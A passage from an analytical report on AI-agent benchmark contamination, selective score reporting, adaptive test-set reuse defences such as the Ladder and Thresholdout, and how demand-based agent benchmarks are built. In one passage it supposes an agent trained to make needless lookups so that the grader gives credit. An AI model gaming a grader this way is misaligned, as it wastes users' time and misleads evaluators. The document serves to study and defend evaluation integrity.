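| B, trained to March | 62% | 51% |
| B's lead | 12 points | 6 points |

Neither model could have trained on the spring tasks, so B's lead of 6 points there reflects better ability. The extra 6 points on the winter tasks, which only B could have seen, suggest exposure. Harder tasks in one quarter would lower both models' scores, so they would have little effect on the gap between the models. An operator would need about 1,100 tasks per quarter for the extra 6 points to reach two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if the calculation accounted for both models attempting the same tasks. SWE-rebench adds far fewer than this in a quarter.

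### New tasks from old code

A task can be new even if its solution is years old. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark covering coding, web design, office work and security. Of its 80 coding tasks, 34 come from real changes to open-source projects. The researchers rewrote each one as a short, informal request, the kind a colleague might send, and left out the cause of the problem. An agent that searches for the wording of the request won't find the original discussion.

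They acknowledge that a model may have seen the original code change in training and, for some security tasks, public analyses of the flaw. They also publish all the tests and reference solutions, so later models can train on those. Their remedies are to replace tasks in new versions and to include optional canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that show up if someone has trained on the files. They claim to have eliminated searchable prompts, but they don't claim that the benchmark is free of contamination.

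Under Jarmak's rule, the 34 tasks would be dated by the original code changes. A task written in July 2026 from a change made in 2021 would be ineligible for almost every current model. The rewriting makes recall harder, but a model that recognises the project and the symptom may still remember the repair.

Bug fixes based on real projects were one of the two hardest categories, averaging a score of 0.47, while invented data-processing tasks averaged 0.94. These results don't suggest that old code made the tasks easy. But the invented tasks also had clearer instructions, so the comparison can't show how much memory contributed to the 0.47.

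Tasks without a public original can still have familiar solutions. Another 24 of the coding tasks are what the paper calls clean-room reimplementations, in which the agent rebuilds a program's behaviour without the original code. A model trained on the original program may be able to reuse its structure. The remaining 22 use fully invented projects, which give more protection, but only if the author has not reused the key facts from an earlier task. In LeakScale, renaming the tables and fields still left an average gain of 4.05 points, 64% of the gain on the exact tasks. If operators make "new" tasks by changing the names in old ones, a good part of any memorisation is likely to carry over.

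Even recent GitHub tasks have public solutions. The SWE-rebench pipeline uses a bug report only after the project has adopted a fix, so the answer is online before the task exists. Models with training cutoffs before the fix can't have trained on it, but an agent with unrestricted web access can look it up.

### How long a task stays new

A model may have memorised a public task if its training data extends past the task's publication date. The task-hosting site Harbor offers 860 ready-to-run tasks from the SWE-rebench leaderboard, sorted by month. This makes it as easy to train on the tasks as to check the results. If only 110 tasks in a collection of this size are newer than a model's cutoff, the other 87% could be in its training data. Jarmak warns that operators will be tempted to combine several batches for a more precise score, which can bring back tasks from before the cutoff.

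In CoArena, a task may stay new for less than an hour. Kovuru and Jannu plan to turn failed runs into training environments for developers, which takes about 22 minutes in their worked example. This doesn't affect the original comparison, because both agents have already finished, but the task can't be a clean test again for any agent that trains on it.

Tasks stay new to models for longer if they are kept private. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, lists SRE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work out how compiled programs function. Experts wrote its 19 programs from scratch, and the group keeps them private, so crawlers can't find the tasks or their solutions online. OpenAI also called for more privately written benchmarks after it dropped SWE-bench Verified. When tasks are private, the main way they can still reach training data is through developers' logs, so an exposure cap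 is useful again. If the operator sends a private task to three of 12 developers and none of them passes it on, the task is still new to the other nine, even if they train their next models years later.

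## Can a developer tune to a benchmark without seeing its tasks again?

A developer that has never received a benchmark's private tasks can't memorise them, but it can still tune to the benchmark. It can train a model on similar tasks, adapt the model to the benchmark's format and grader, or submit many versions and publish only the best score. The first two methods work because the benchmark's tasks have features in common, and the third works because scores vary by chance. None of them requires the same task to appear twice, so an exposure cap doesn't prevent them.

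### Training on similar tasks

The lead of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared once every model had the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also showed that practice alone can produce a lead of this size. They gave copies of older models, from before November 2023, extra training on multiple-choice questions or school mathematics. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads. When both groups then received the same further training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

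Practice can also change a ranking. At equal training compute, the Qwen 1.5 models at first outperformed the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and Pythia did no better than guessing. After all three families had the same practice, none was ahead.

Agent developers now build large numbers of practice tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks. It reports checking every instruction for identical passages, near-duplicates and shared meaning against 3,251 tasks and questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench and the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests. This is a sensible check for memorisation, but a training set can pass it and still consist of the same kind of work as the benchmark.

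Software can also turn a few known tasks into many new ones. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of 263 task pairs from sample instructions in eight existing agent benchmarks. Language models expanded the instructions, wrote 42 simulated environments with 541 tools, and wrote the tasks. A script replayed each task's reference solution and rejected the task if the solution failed. Three reviewers each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be well designed. Liu and colleagues made these tasks for testing, but a developer could make practice tasks the same way.

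*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users type a prompt, receive replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging its replies against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

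| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Repeated prompts probably explain only a small part of the 26-point rise. Nine percent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared in January 2025 in identical or nearly identical form. If a similar share of ArenaHard was in the training data and the model won all of those comparisons, its win rate would rise by about 7 points.

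The experiment demonstrates that practice on one sample of prompts can greatly raise a score on another. Arena objected that the result doesn't carry over to its live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge. That is a fair objection, but only to the size of the effect on Arena's own ranking.

### Adapting to the format and the grader

A developer can also prepare a model for the way a benchmark asks questions and scores answers. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU by answer probabilities, as they had done for ARC and HellaSwag, newer models' lead over older ones fell from about 7 points to 0.8. Most of the lead had come from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

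People grade the models on Arena, and a developer can tune a model to their preferences. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

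Developers could adapt agents in a similar way. Claw-Eval-Live's grader checks service logs, so a developer could train an agent to open every relevant record before it writes a report, which would help users. The developer could also train the agent to make needless lookups in case the grader gives credit for them, which would only waste users' time. Either habit could raise the score on tasks the agent has never seen.

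### When is tuning a real gain?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare tuning to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of the sport. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation before a test, so that any remaining lead reflects something more than practice.

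*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the outcome of this test depends on the practice material, since training the same model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores. The practice data for MMLU focuses on reading comprehension, although MMLU tests general knowledge. In specialist fields such as medicine, experts would have to write the data, which would be expensive. The paper therefore proposes a method that needs no separate training set. For agents, an outside operator also can't retrain a closed model unless its developer allows it.

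Equal preparation helps to compare models, but customers want to know whether a gain carries over to their own work. An operator can check this by testing the agent, before and after tuning, on the same kinds of jobs with different tools, instructions and graders. Suppose tuning raises the pass rate on the benchmark by 15 points. If the pass rate on the altered jobs also rises by about 15 points, the agent has become better at the work. If it rises by only 3, most of the gain is specific to the benchmark.

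Such a comparison needs many tasks. With 105 separate tasks for each of the four pass rates, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of almost 10 points, so a gap of 12 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks per pass rate, the standard error is about 3.

The flat MMLU scores in the Arena experiment are a weaker test of this kind. Singh and colleagues take them as a sign that the gains were narrow. But MMLU measures knowledge, so training that made a chatbot more helpful in conversation might not raise its MMLU score.

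### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

Developers usually finish a project with several candidate versions. If they can test all of them privately, they can publish the highest score and drop the rest. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on Arena.

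To see how much luck matters, they entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from this noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its simulation inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

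The duplicate entries suggest a figure in between. Their intervals were roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best also brings a real gain.

Arena argues more convincingly that the error shrinks because a model keeps collecting votes after its release. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, but marks the published score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived. An agent benchmark that tests each version only once has no later results to reduce the error.

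Suppose a developer submits ten versions of an agent to a benchmark, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and each run has 105 tasks. The standard error of one score is again 4.8 points, or √(0.6 × 0.4 / 105). If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 7.4 points, above the true value. A developer who publishes the highest score can therefore expect to report about 67%.

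| Equal versions submitted | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 7.4 points |
| 27 | 9.6 points |
| 50 | 10.8 points |

An honest competitor with a true pass rate of 65% who submits only once would rank below the best of these ten about two-thirds of the time.

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is closer to true when each version gets a fresh random draw from a large pool. If all ten versions attempt the same 105 tasks, an easy set raises all their scores together, so the developer gains nothing from that luck by picking the best score. With separate draws, one version will probably get an unusually easy set. When the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 7.4 points to 3.7. An operator who introduces random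 draws to limit exposure can therefore increase the amount by which selective reporting inflates a score.

Private testing also gives a developer more material to train on. Singh and colleagues report that testing three versions instead of one raised their share of collected prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. An agent benchmark could instead let the developer choose a version, run it again on new tasks and publish only the second score. Luck in the first run doesn't affect the second, so the expected score is 60% again, but the second run uses another 105 tasks.

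### What repeated scores give away

A developer can go further and use each score to design the next version. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set, which has nothing to do with adaptive testing. If a developer finishes k versions before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score on n tasks is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The error then grows very slowly with k. This formula no longer applies when later versions depend on earlier scores.

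*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet tends to agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test with n questions, the final sheet beats 50% by on the order of √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing that would help with a new question.

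Careless analysts can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 test cases with random labels, so no program's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst used the test set to help choose 500 variables, then measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same test set.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it is a clear improvement. In terms of pass rates, it works as follows:

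1. The operator scores the new version on a hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the developer's best published score by more than a set step η, the operator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise the operator repeats the old score.

With a step of 5 points and a published score of 60%, a version that scores 63% gets 60% again, and one that scores 66% gets 65%. The published score can rise only about 1/η times, however many versions the developer submits. The developer therefore receives little information, and few different sequences of published scores are possible. Blum and Hardt apply the formula for finished versions to every version that could arise along any of these sequences. With a suitable step, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

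(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the developer learns about them only through the published scores. If the operator keeps a separate Ladder for each developer, the proof also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

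Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for versions finished in advance. The excess from picking the best of k equal versions grows at about the same rate, so the Ladder can't eliminate it.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout also answers questions about versions that don't improve on the best. It uses a training set, which the developer can see, and a hidden test set, the holdout. For an agent benchmark, these could be public practice tasks and private tasks. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each version in this way:

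1. It calculates the version's average score on both sets.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden-set average plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single hidden case from having much influence on the answers. For m questions, Dwork and colleagues prove that all answers given before B overfitted questions have occurred are within τ of the true value, with probability 1 − β, if n is at least of the order of

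(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The developer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them overfit. The proof also requires that the data be drawn independently from one distribution and that the developer consult the test set only through the algorithm.

The table shows how many tasks are enough, under the exact versions of these bounds, to guarantee an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence on an agent benchmark.

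| Method | 10 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| All versions finished before any score is known | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Ladder (best score only) | 220,000 | 350,000 |
| Reusable holdout with a budget of 1 | 4.1 million | 6.9 million |

A benchmark with 105 tasks falls far below all of these numbers. But the proofs cover the worst case, and both methods worked with far less data in experiments. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step size had only a small bias under the voting attack with 4,000 hidden answers. It also nearly reproduced the original ranking of 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the random-label simulation with 10,000 hidden cases and looser settings than the proof requires.

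### Reuse did less harm than feared

Image recognition researchers had compared models on the same public test sets for almost a decade, so they had good reason to worry that models had been tuned to those sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

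The ranking of models hardly changed on the new tests, and the better models lost less accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback to exploit. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

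Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants saw their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and a separate part determined the winner. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the searches.

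There are several possible reasons. Competing models often make the same mistakes, so testing many of them reveals less about the test set than testing as many dissimilar models, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who keep only clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst-case bias is smaller when each question has more possible answers. An agent task has a vast number of possible outputs, so random guessing should reveal even less.

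The size of the test set matters too. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 cases. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so it is about ten times as large with 105 tasks as with 10,000. One of the few Kaggle competitions with a substantial gap between public and private scores had a public test set of only 90 cases. Roelofs and colleagues treat it as an outlier, but its test set is closer in size to an agent benchmark than those of the other competitions.

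### Hiding scores and hiding tasks

The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit what a developer can learn from scores, whereas an exposure cap limits which tasks the developer receives.

| Practice | Exposure cap | Ladder or reusable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Training on tasks from server logs | Slows it | No protection |
| Using scores to fit a fixed set of tasks | Little protection | Limits it |
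| Publishing the best of many equal versions | No protection | Partial protection |
| Training on similar tasks | No protection | No protection |

Both proofs fail if a developer trains on logged tasks, because the next version then depends on the tasks' content as well as the scores. An operator that lets tasks reach developers' servers therefore can't use the Ladder in place of a cap.

Training on similar tasks doesn't violate the proofs' assumptions. The proofs guarantee that a published score is close to the model's true average on the kind of task in the benchmark, and such training raises that average. By this standard, a tuned model's higher score is correct even if the improvement is useless outside the benchmark. Replacing every task after each run wouldn't change this if the developer can predict what the next tasks will be like.

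## How are public demand signals turned into agent tasks?

Developers can practise for unseen tasks if they know what kind of work the tasks will involve. Many benchmark operators choose that work themselves. Others start from a demand signal, meaning public evidence of what people want agents to do. Claw-Eval-Live bases its mix of tasks on download counts and describes each step in enough detail to show how much of the signal remains in the final tasks.

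### From downloads to candidate tasks

The downloads come from ClawHub, a marketplace of add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI models work with a user's files and applications. Each add-on, called a skill, equips an agent for some kind of job. In April 2026, Li and colleagues took a snapshot of the 500 most popular skills.

A skill's name makes a poor task description, because one skill may suggest several tasks and one task may need several skills. The researchers therefore grouped the skills into workflow patterns, according to the user's goal, the files or records involved, and the place where the agent does the work. They then assigned each pattern to a broader family, such as document transformation. If r_p is pattern p's share of the total popularity, the weight of family f is

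w_f = (sum of r_p over the patterns in f) / (sum of r_p over all patterns).

A family whose skills account for 200,000 of a million downloads has a weight of 0.2. On the project's website, Li and colleagues give the largest weight, 27.4%, to workspace repair, which means fixing files and programs on a computer. Document transformation is second, with 22.3%.

The weights influence how many task seeds each family gets. A seed is a short specification of the user's goal, the tools, the evidence a correct run should leave behind and what the grader will check. According to the website, the researchers expanded 24 seeds into full tasks with the help of a language model. They tried out the tasks on pilot models and kept 157 candidates that ran properly, gave reproducible results and produced different scores for different models. That is six or seven candidates per seed on average, so many of them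 probably have a similar structure.

Li and colleagues don't treat downloads as a measure of how often people do a job or how much it is worth. Someone who installs a skill and never opens it counts as much as someone who uses it every day. If OpenClaw can do a job without an installed skill, the job may not show up in the downloads.

### Choosing 105 of the 157

The researchers chose the final tasks with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For each candidate task t, the variable x_t is 1 if the task goes into the release and 0 if it doesn't.

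They first ranked five pilot models from best to worst: Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Five models make ten pairs. For each pair (i, j), with i ranked above j, p_t(i, j) is 1 if model i scored at least as well as model j on task t, and 0 otherwise. The integer program maximises

Σ_t Σ_(i<j) p_t(i, j) × x_t

under three constraints:

- The release has exactly N tasks, here 105.
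- Each of 22 fine-grained task families has at least one task.
- No task is one that all the pilot models passed or all of them failed.

In effect, each candidate task scores between 0 and 10 points for agreement with the pilot ranking. Because a task's points don't depend on which others are chosen, the solution is to take the best eligible task from each of the 22 families and fill the other 83 places with the highest-scoring tasks left.

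The table works out the points for three tasks, using the published scores in place of the pilot scores.

| Task | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet | GLM-5 | Kimi | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales reconciliation | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 9 |
| Meeting preparation | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 4 |
| Disk usage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

Ties count as agreement, so a task on which all five models perform equally well gets the maximum score even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Only the third constraint excludes such tasks.

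None of the constraints includes the family weights. At a weight of 27.4%, workspace repair would get about 29 of the 105 tasks, but the paper lists only 18 (17%). The website still gives its share of the benchmark as 27%. Some of the difference may arise because the paper uses one set of family labels for weighting and another for selection. Even so, the downloads influenced which tasks the researchers wrote more than which ones they released.

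#### Rewarding the expected order

It makes sense to prefer tasks on which stronger models do better. Exam operators also distrust a question that weak candidates answer correctly more often than strong ones, because it is often faulty. But they can base that judgment on thousands of candidates. Here, the ranking came from five models, which were then compared on the tasks chosen to fit it.

A simplified case shows how large the bias could get. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each independently passes 60% of the 157 candidate tasks. B then passes about 38 tasks that A fails. If the pilot ranking puts A first and only this pair counts, the best selection drops those 38 tasks and any 14 others. If both models repeat their pilot results, A leads B by more than 20 percentage points on the release.

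The bias in Claw-Eval-Live is probably much smaller, because its ten model pairs push the selection in different directions and the selection could drop only 52 tasks. Still, the five pilot models finished in exactly their pilot order, and the leaderboard isn't independent confirmation of that order. Claude Opus ranks higher in all four of its pairs, so the selection also favors it over models outside the pilot.

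Li and colleagues call the pilot order a practical device, not a permanent ranking. An operator could avoid the problem by piloting tasks on models that won't appear on the leaderboard. The operator could also favour tasks with a large spread of scores, whichever model comes out ahead.

#### Showing tasks to developers before release

Pilot runs also expose tasks early. If the researchers used the developers' own online services, Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI received the candidate tasks, including those the researchers later rejected, before the benchmark came out.

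OpenAI may have received more information than the others because GPT-5.4 also judged qualities that fixed checks can't measure, such as whether a report is complete. Each request to the judge contains the instruction, a record of the agent's run and the scoring rubric, so it reveals how the grader works. An exposure cap that counts only runs would not count these requests. An operator would have to run both the pilot models and the judge on its own machines to keep its tasks secret.

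Claw-Eval-Live's website shows anyone the full instructions, tools and grading details for all 105 tasks, so early access only let people see them sooner.

### What the April 2026 release measured

In April 2026 the 13 models' pass rates ranged from 43.8% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures don't describe what current agents can do.

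All 13 models passed the same 19 tasks, and none passed another 27. The other 59 tasks separated the models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51 of them and Doubao Seed 2.0 passed 27, a gap of 41 percentage points, compared with 23 on the whole benchmark.

Only 59 of the 105 tasks help separate these models, which limits exposure control. If an operator drew 30 tasks per run from those 59, the highest exposure rate would be at least 0.51. Drawing at random from all 105 would reduce that lower bound to 0.286, but on average 44% of the tasks drawn would not help separate the models.

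The integer program should have excluded tasks that every model passes or every model fails. Li and colleagues explain that they used a more permissive pass rule during selection. A lower pass mark could account for the 27 tasks that every model failed, since the pilot models may have differed at scores below 0.80. It can't account for the 19 tasks that every model passed, because a score of 0.80 also clears any lower mark. Some pilot model must have failed those tasks, perhaps by chance or because the pilot included weaker models.

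The hard tasks were concentrated in a few kinds of work. No model passed any of the four management tasks or more than two of the nine human resources tasks, but every model passed at least 72.2% of the 18 terminal and workspace tasks. Pass rates alone don't show whether a task that every model fails is difficult or has a faulty grader.

The Claw-Eval-Live website announced version 1.1 for the third quarter of 2026 and version 1.2 for the fourth. No public sign of version 1.1 had been found by early December 2026, although an update posted only on the project's site could have been missed. The benchmark therefore shows how to build one release from a demand signal, but it does not yet show that an operator can keep to a quarterly schedule.

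### Tasks from private work sessions

Usage logs record what people asked an agent to do, so they reflect demand more closely than downloads do. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark built from such logs. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation using its internal OpenClaw system in their ordinary work.

Very few sessions became tasks.

| Stage | Number remaining |
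|---|---|
| Calls to a model | 450,766 |
| Separate sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions with tools available | 76,155 |
| After removing automatic messages | 40,713 |
| Clear requests, without secrets or duplicates | 6,995 |
| Outcome that a program could check | 5,260 |
| Drafted as tasks | 414 |
| Released | 281 |

The release contains about one task for every 271 tool-use sessions. The researchers sampled from the 40,713 cleaned sessions in proportion to each category, with a minimum for rare ones, to keep the quality filters from determining the mix of work. For each sampled session, they rebuilt the starting files, rewrote the employee's message so it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. They rejected requests that relied on private services they couldn't imitate and requests whose results were a matter of taste.

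The checks can still leave out what the employee cared about. One task is to write a script that animates the chain rule, a formula from calculus. The checker confirms that the script compiles and defines at least six of seven required scenes, among other things. It doesn't test whether the animation would help anyone understand the chain rule.

#### How close are the tasks to actual use?

Lv and colleagues compare the benchmark with the logs by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If p and q are the shares of a category in the two collections, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

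JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where the sums run over all categories. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

The released tasks' divergence from the 76,155 sessions was 0.029 for task type, 0.023 for the number of user messages, 0.045 for the number of available tools and 0.023 for the number of tool calls. The researchers conclude that the filtering preserved the observable distribution of real use.

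A divergence below 0.05 can still correspond to a shift of 20 percentage points. For example, if there were only two types of task, split 50–50 in the logs and 70–30 in the benchmark, the divergence would be 0.030, about the same as the measured value for type of task.

A separate comparison sorts several benchmarks into a common set of task categories, so its values can't be compared with the four above. It uses both the original logs and 11,638 later sessions. The later sessions supplied no tasks for the main release but yielded 34 for an update.

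| Benchmark | Distance from original sessions | Distance from later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| WildClawBench | 0.283 | 0.336 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.335 | 0.402 |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 0.640 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 0.922 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Claw-Eval in this table is the predecessor of Claw-Eval-Live. RealClawBench is the closest match, but about 27% of its tasks would have to move to another category to match the original sessions exactly. A benchmark is expected to resemble the logs it was built from, so the later sessions make the comparison fairer, although they come from the same organisation. WebArena scores 1.000 because its website tasks fall outside the categories found in these logs, which doesn't mean there is no demand for such work.

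#### Same program, different work

Claw-Eval-Live and RealClawBench both start from OpenClaw, but they test different kinds of work. In Claw-Eval-Live, 87 of the 105 tasks use simulated business services. In RealClawBench, the largest categories are searching data or code (31% of tasks), fixing code (22%) and creating files (20%).

Five models appear in both sets of results, and their order is very different.

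| Model | Pass rate, Claw-Eval-Live | Pass rate, RealClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.9% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first of 13 models on Claw-Eval-Live but twelfth of 14 on RealClawBench, where the newer Claude Opus 4.7 led with 65.8%. The different kinds of work could explain this, but the benchmarks also differ in time limits and graders, and Claw-Eval-Live's selection favoured Claude Opus. Even so, an operator can't assume that tasks drawn from different sources of demand will rank models in the same order.

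### Whose demand does each source record?

Private logs can also cover life outside work. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. They grouped similar requests automatically and gave the 250 largest groups to GPT-6.1 Sol, which read 100 requests from each and judged 233 groups coherent. The model then wrote a short scenario for each group, and human developers created tasks from the scenarios.

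Koc (2026) says in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that ShellBench measures "the everyday work people actually delegate". The topics come from real requests, but the developers made up the files and details. One task is to find a restaurant that suits every guest at a dinner, using saved listings and emails that contradict each other. Developers who build tasks this way don't need to publish anyone's private files, but they decide much of what makes the tasks hard.

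An operator without access to logs can collect questions that people post online. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gathered them from question-and-answer sites, social media and professional forums, dropped those that a simple search could answer, and kept 1,112 cases that required tools. Most of the original questions had no single right answer, so annotators revised them to have one. When a category had no suitable user question, annotators wrote one from their own experience. The final set has 374 tasks, most of them in Chinese. Public posts mainly record problems that people couldn't solve on their own and were willing to discuss in public.

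Businesses can also describe their needs directly. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 94 tasks based on requirements from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The researchers deliberately kept some of the vagueness of real business requests. The companies' needs are genuine, but seven companies can't represent business demand in general.

Freelance markets also show what clients were willing to pay for work. The Remote Labor Index measures whole remote-work projects against what contractors were paid, according to *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). However, these markets don't include work that companies give to their own staff.

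JobBench is based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Reporters, for example, would like it to check facts against reference material. The benchmark's 130 tasks cover 35 occupations, chosen for their high total wages and their workers' strong desire for automation. A survey can reveal demand for work that agents can't yet do, which usage logs tend to miss because people stop asking for things that fail. But workers may not delegate the duties they say they would.

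| Benchmark | Evidence of demand | Whose demand | Tasks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval-Live | Skill downloads | People who install OpenClaw skills | 105 | All tasks and grading details |
| RealClawBench | Work sessions | Employees of one organisation | 281 | All tasks and their checkers |
| ShellBench | Requests to assistants | Users who agreed to share them | 100 | 20 tasks chosen for release |
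| LiveAgentBench | Online posts | People who ask in public, mostly in Chinese | 374 | Described as open source |
| AlphaEval | Business requirements | Seven companies | 94 | Evaluation software |
| JobBench | Survey answers | Over 1,500 workers | 130 | Dataset |

The logs that RealClawBench uses as evidence of demand are private, but a developer can download the finished tasks and train on them. The same is true of Claw-Eval-Live's tasks, so an exposure cap can't protect either benchmark.

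ShellBench's other 80 tasks, which are unpublished, could benefit from a cap, but Koc and colleagues tested every model on all 100 tasks. Twelve models from six developers made a total of 531 attempts at each task. Two of those models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had already attempted the tasks during review, and GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the answers to 90 of them. After one round of testing, all six developers could hold the 80 unpublished tasks unless they delete what their servers receive.

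## Can developers predict or influence tasks drawn from public demand?

Developers can watch a public demand signal and sometimes change it. For example, anyone can see the ClawHub download counts behind Claw-Eval-Live. A developer can use them to guess what the next release will test, or inflate them to push the release towards tasks its agent does well. How much either tactic helps depends on what else the operator makes public.

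### What can the operator make public?

Exam operators usually publish a content plan, which lists the topics and each one's share of the questions, but keep the questions secret. Candidates learn what to study from the plan, and this isn't generally considered a leak. The operator of a demand-based benchmark can publish or withhold four kinds of information.

| Layer | In Claw-Eval-Live | What a developer can do with it |
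|---|---|---|
| Demand signal | Public download counts | Estimate the next mix, or try to change it |
| Mix of task types | Published weights for six families | Practise in the same proportions |
| Generating procedure | Described as scripts that anyone can rerun | Make similar tasks in bulk |
| Tasks | All 105 public, with grading details | Train on the exact tasks |

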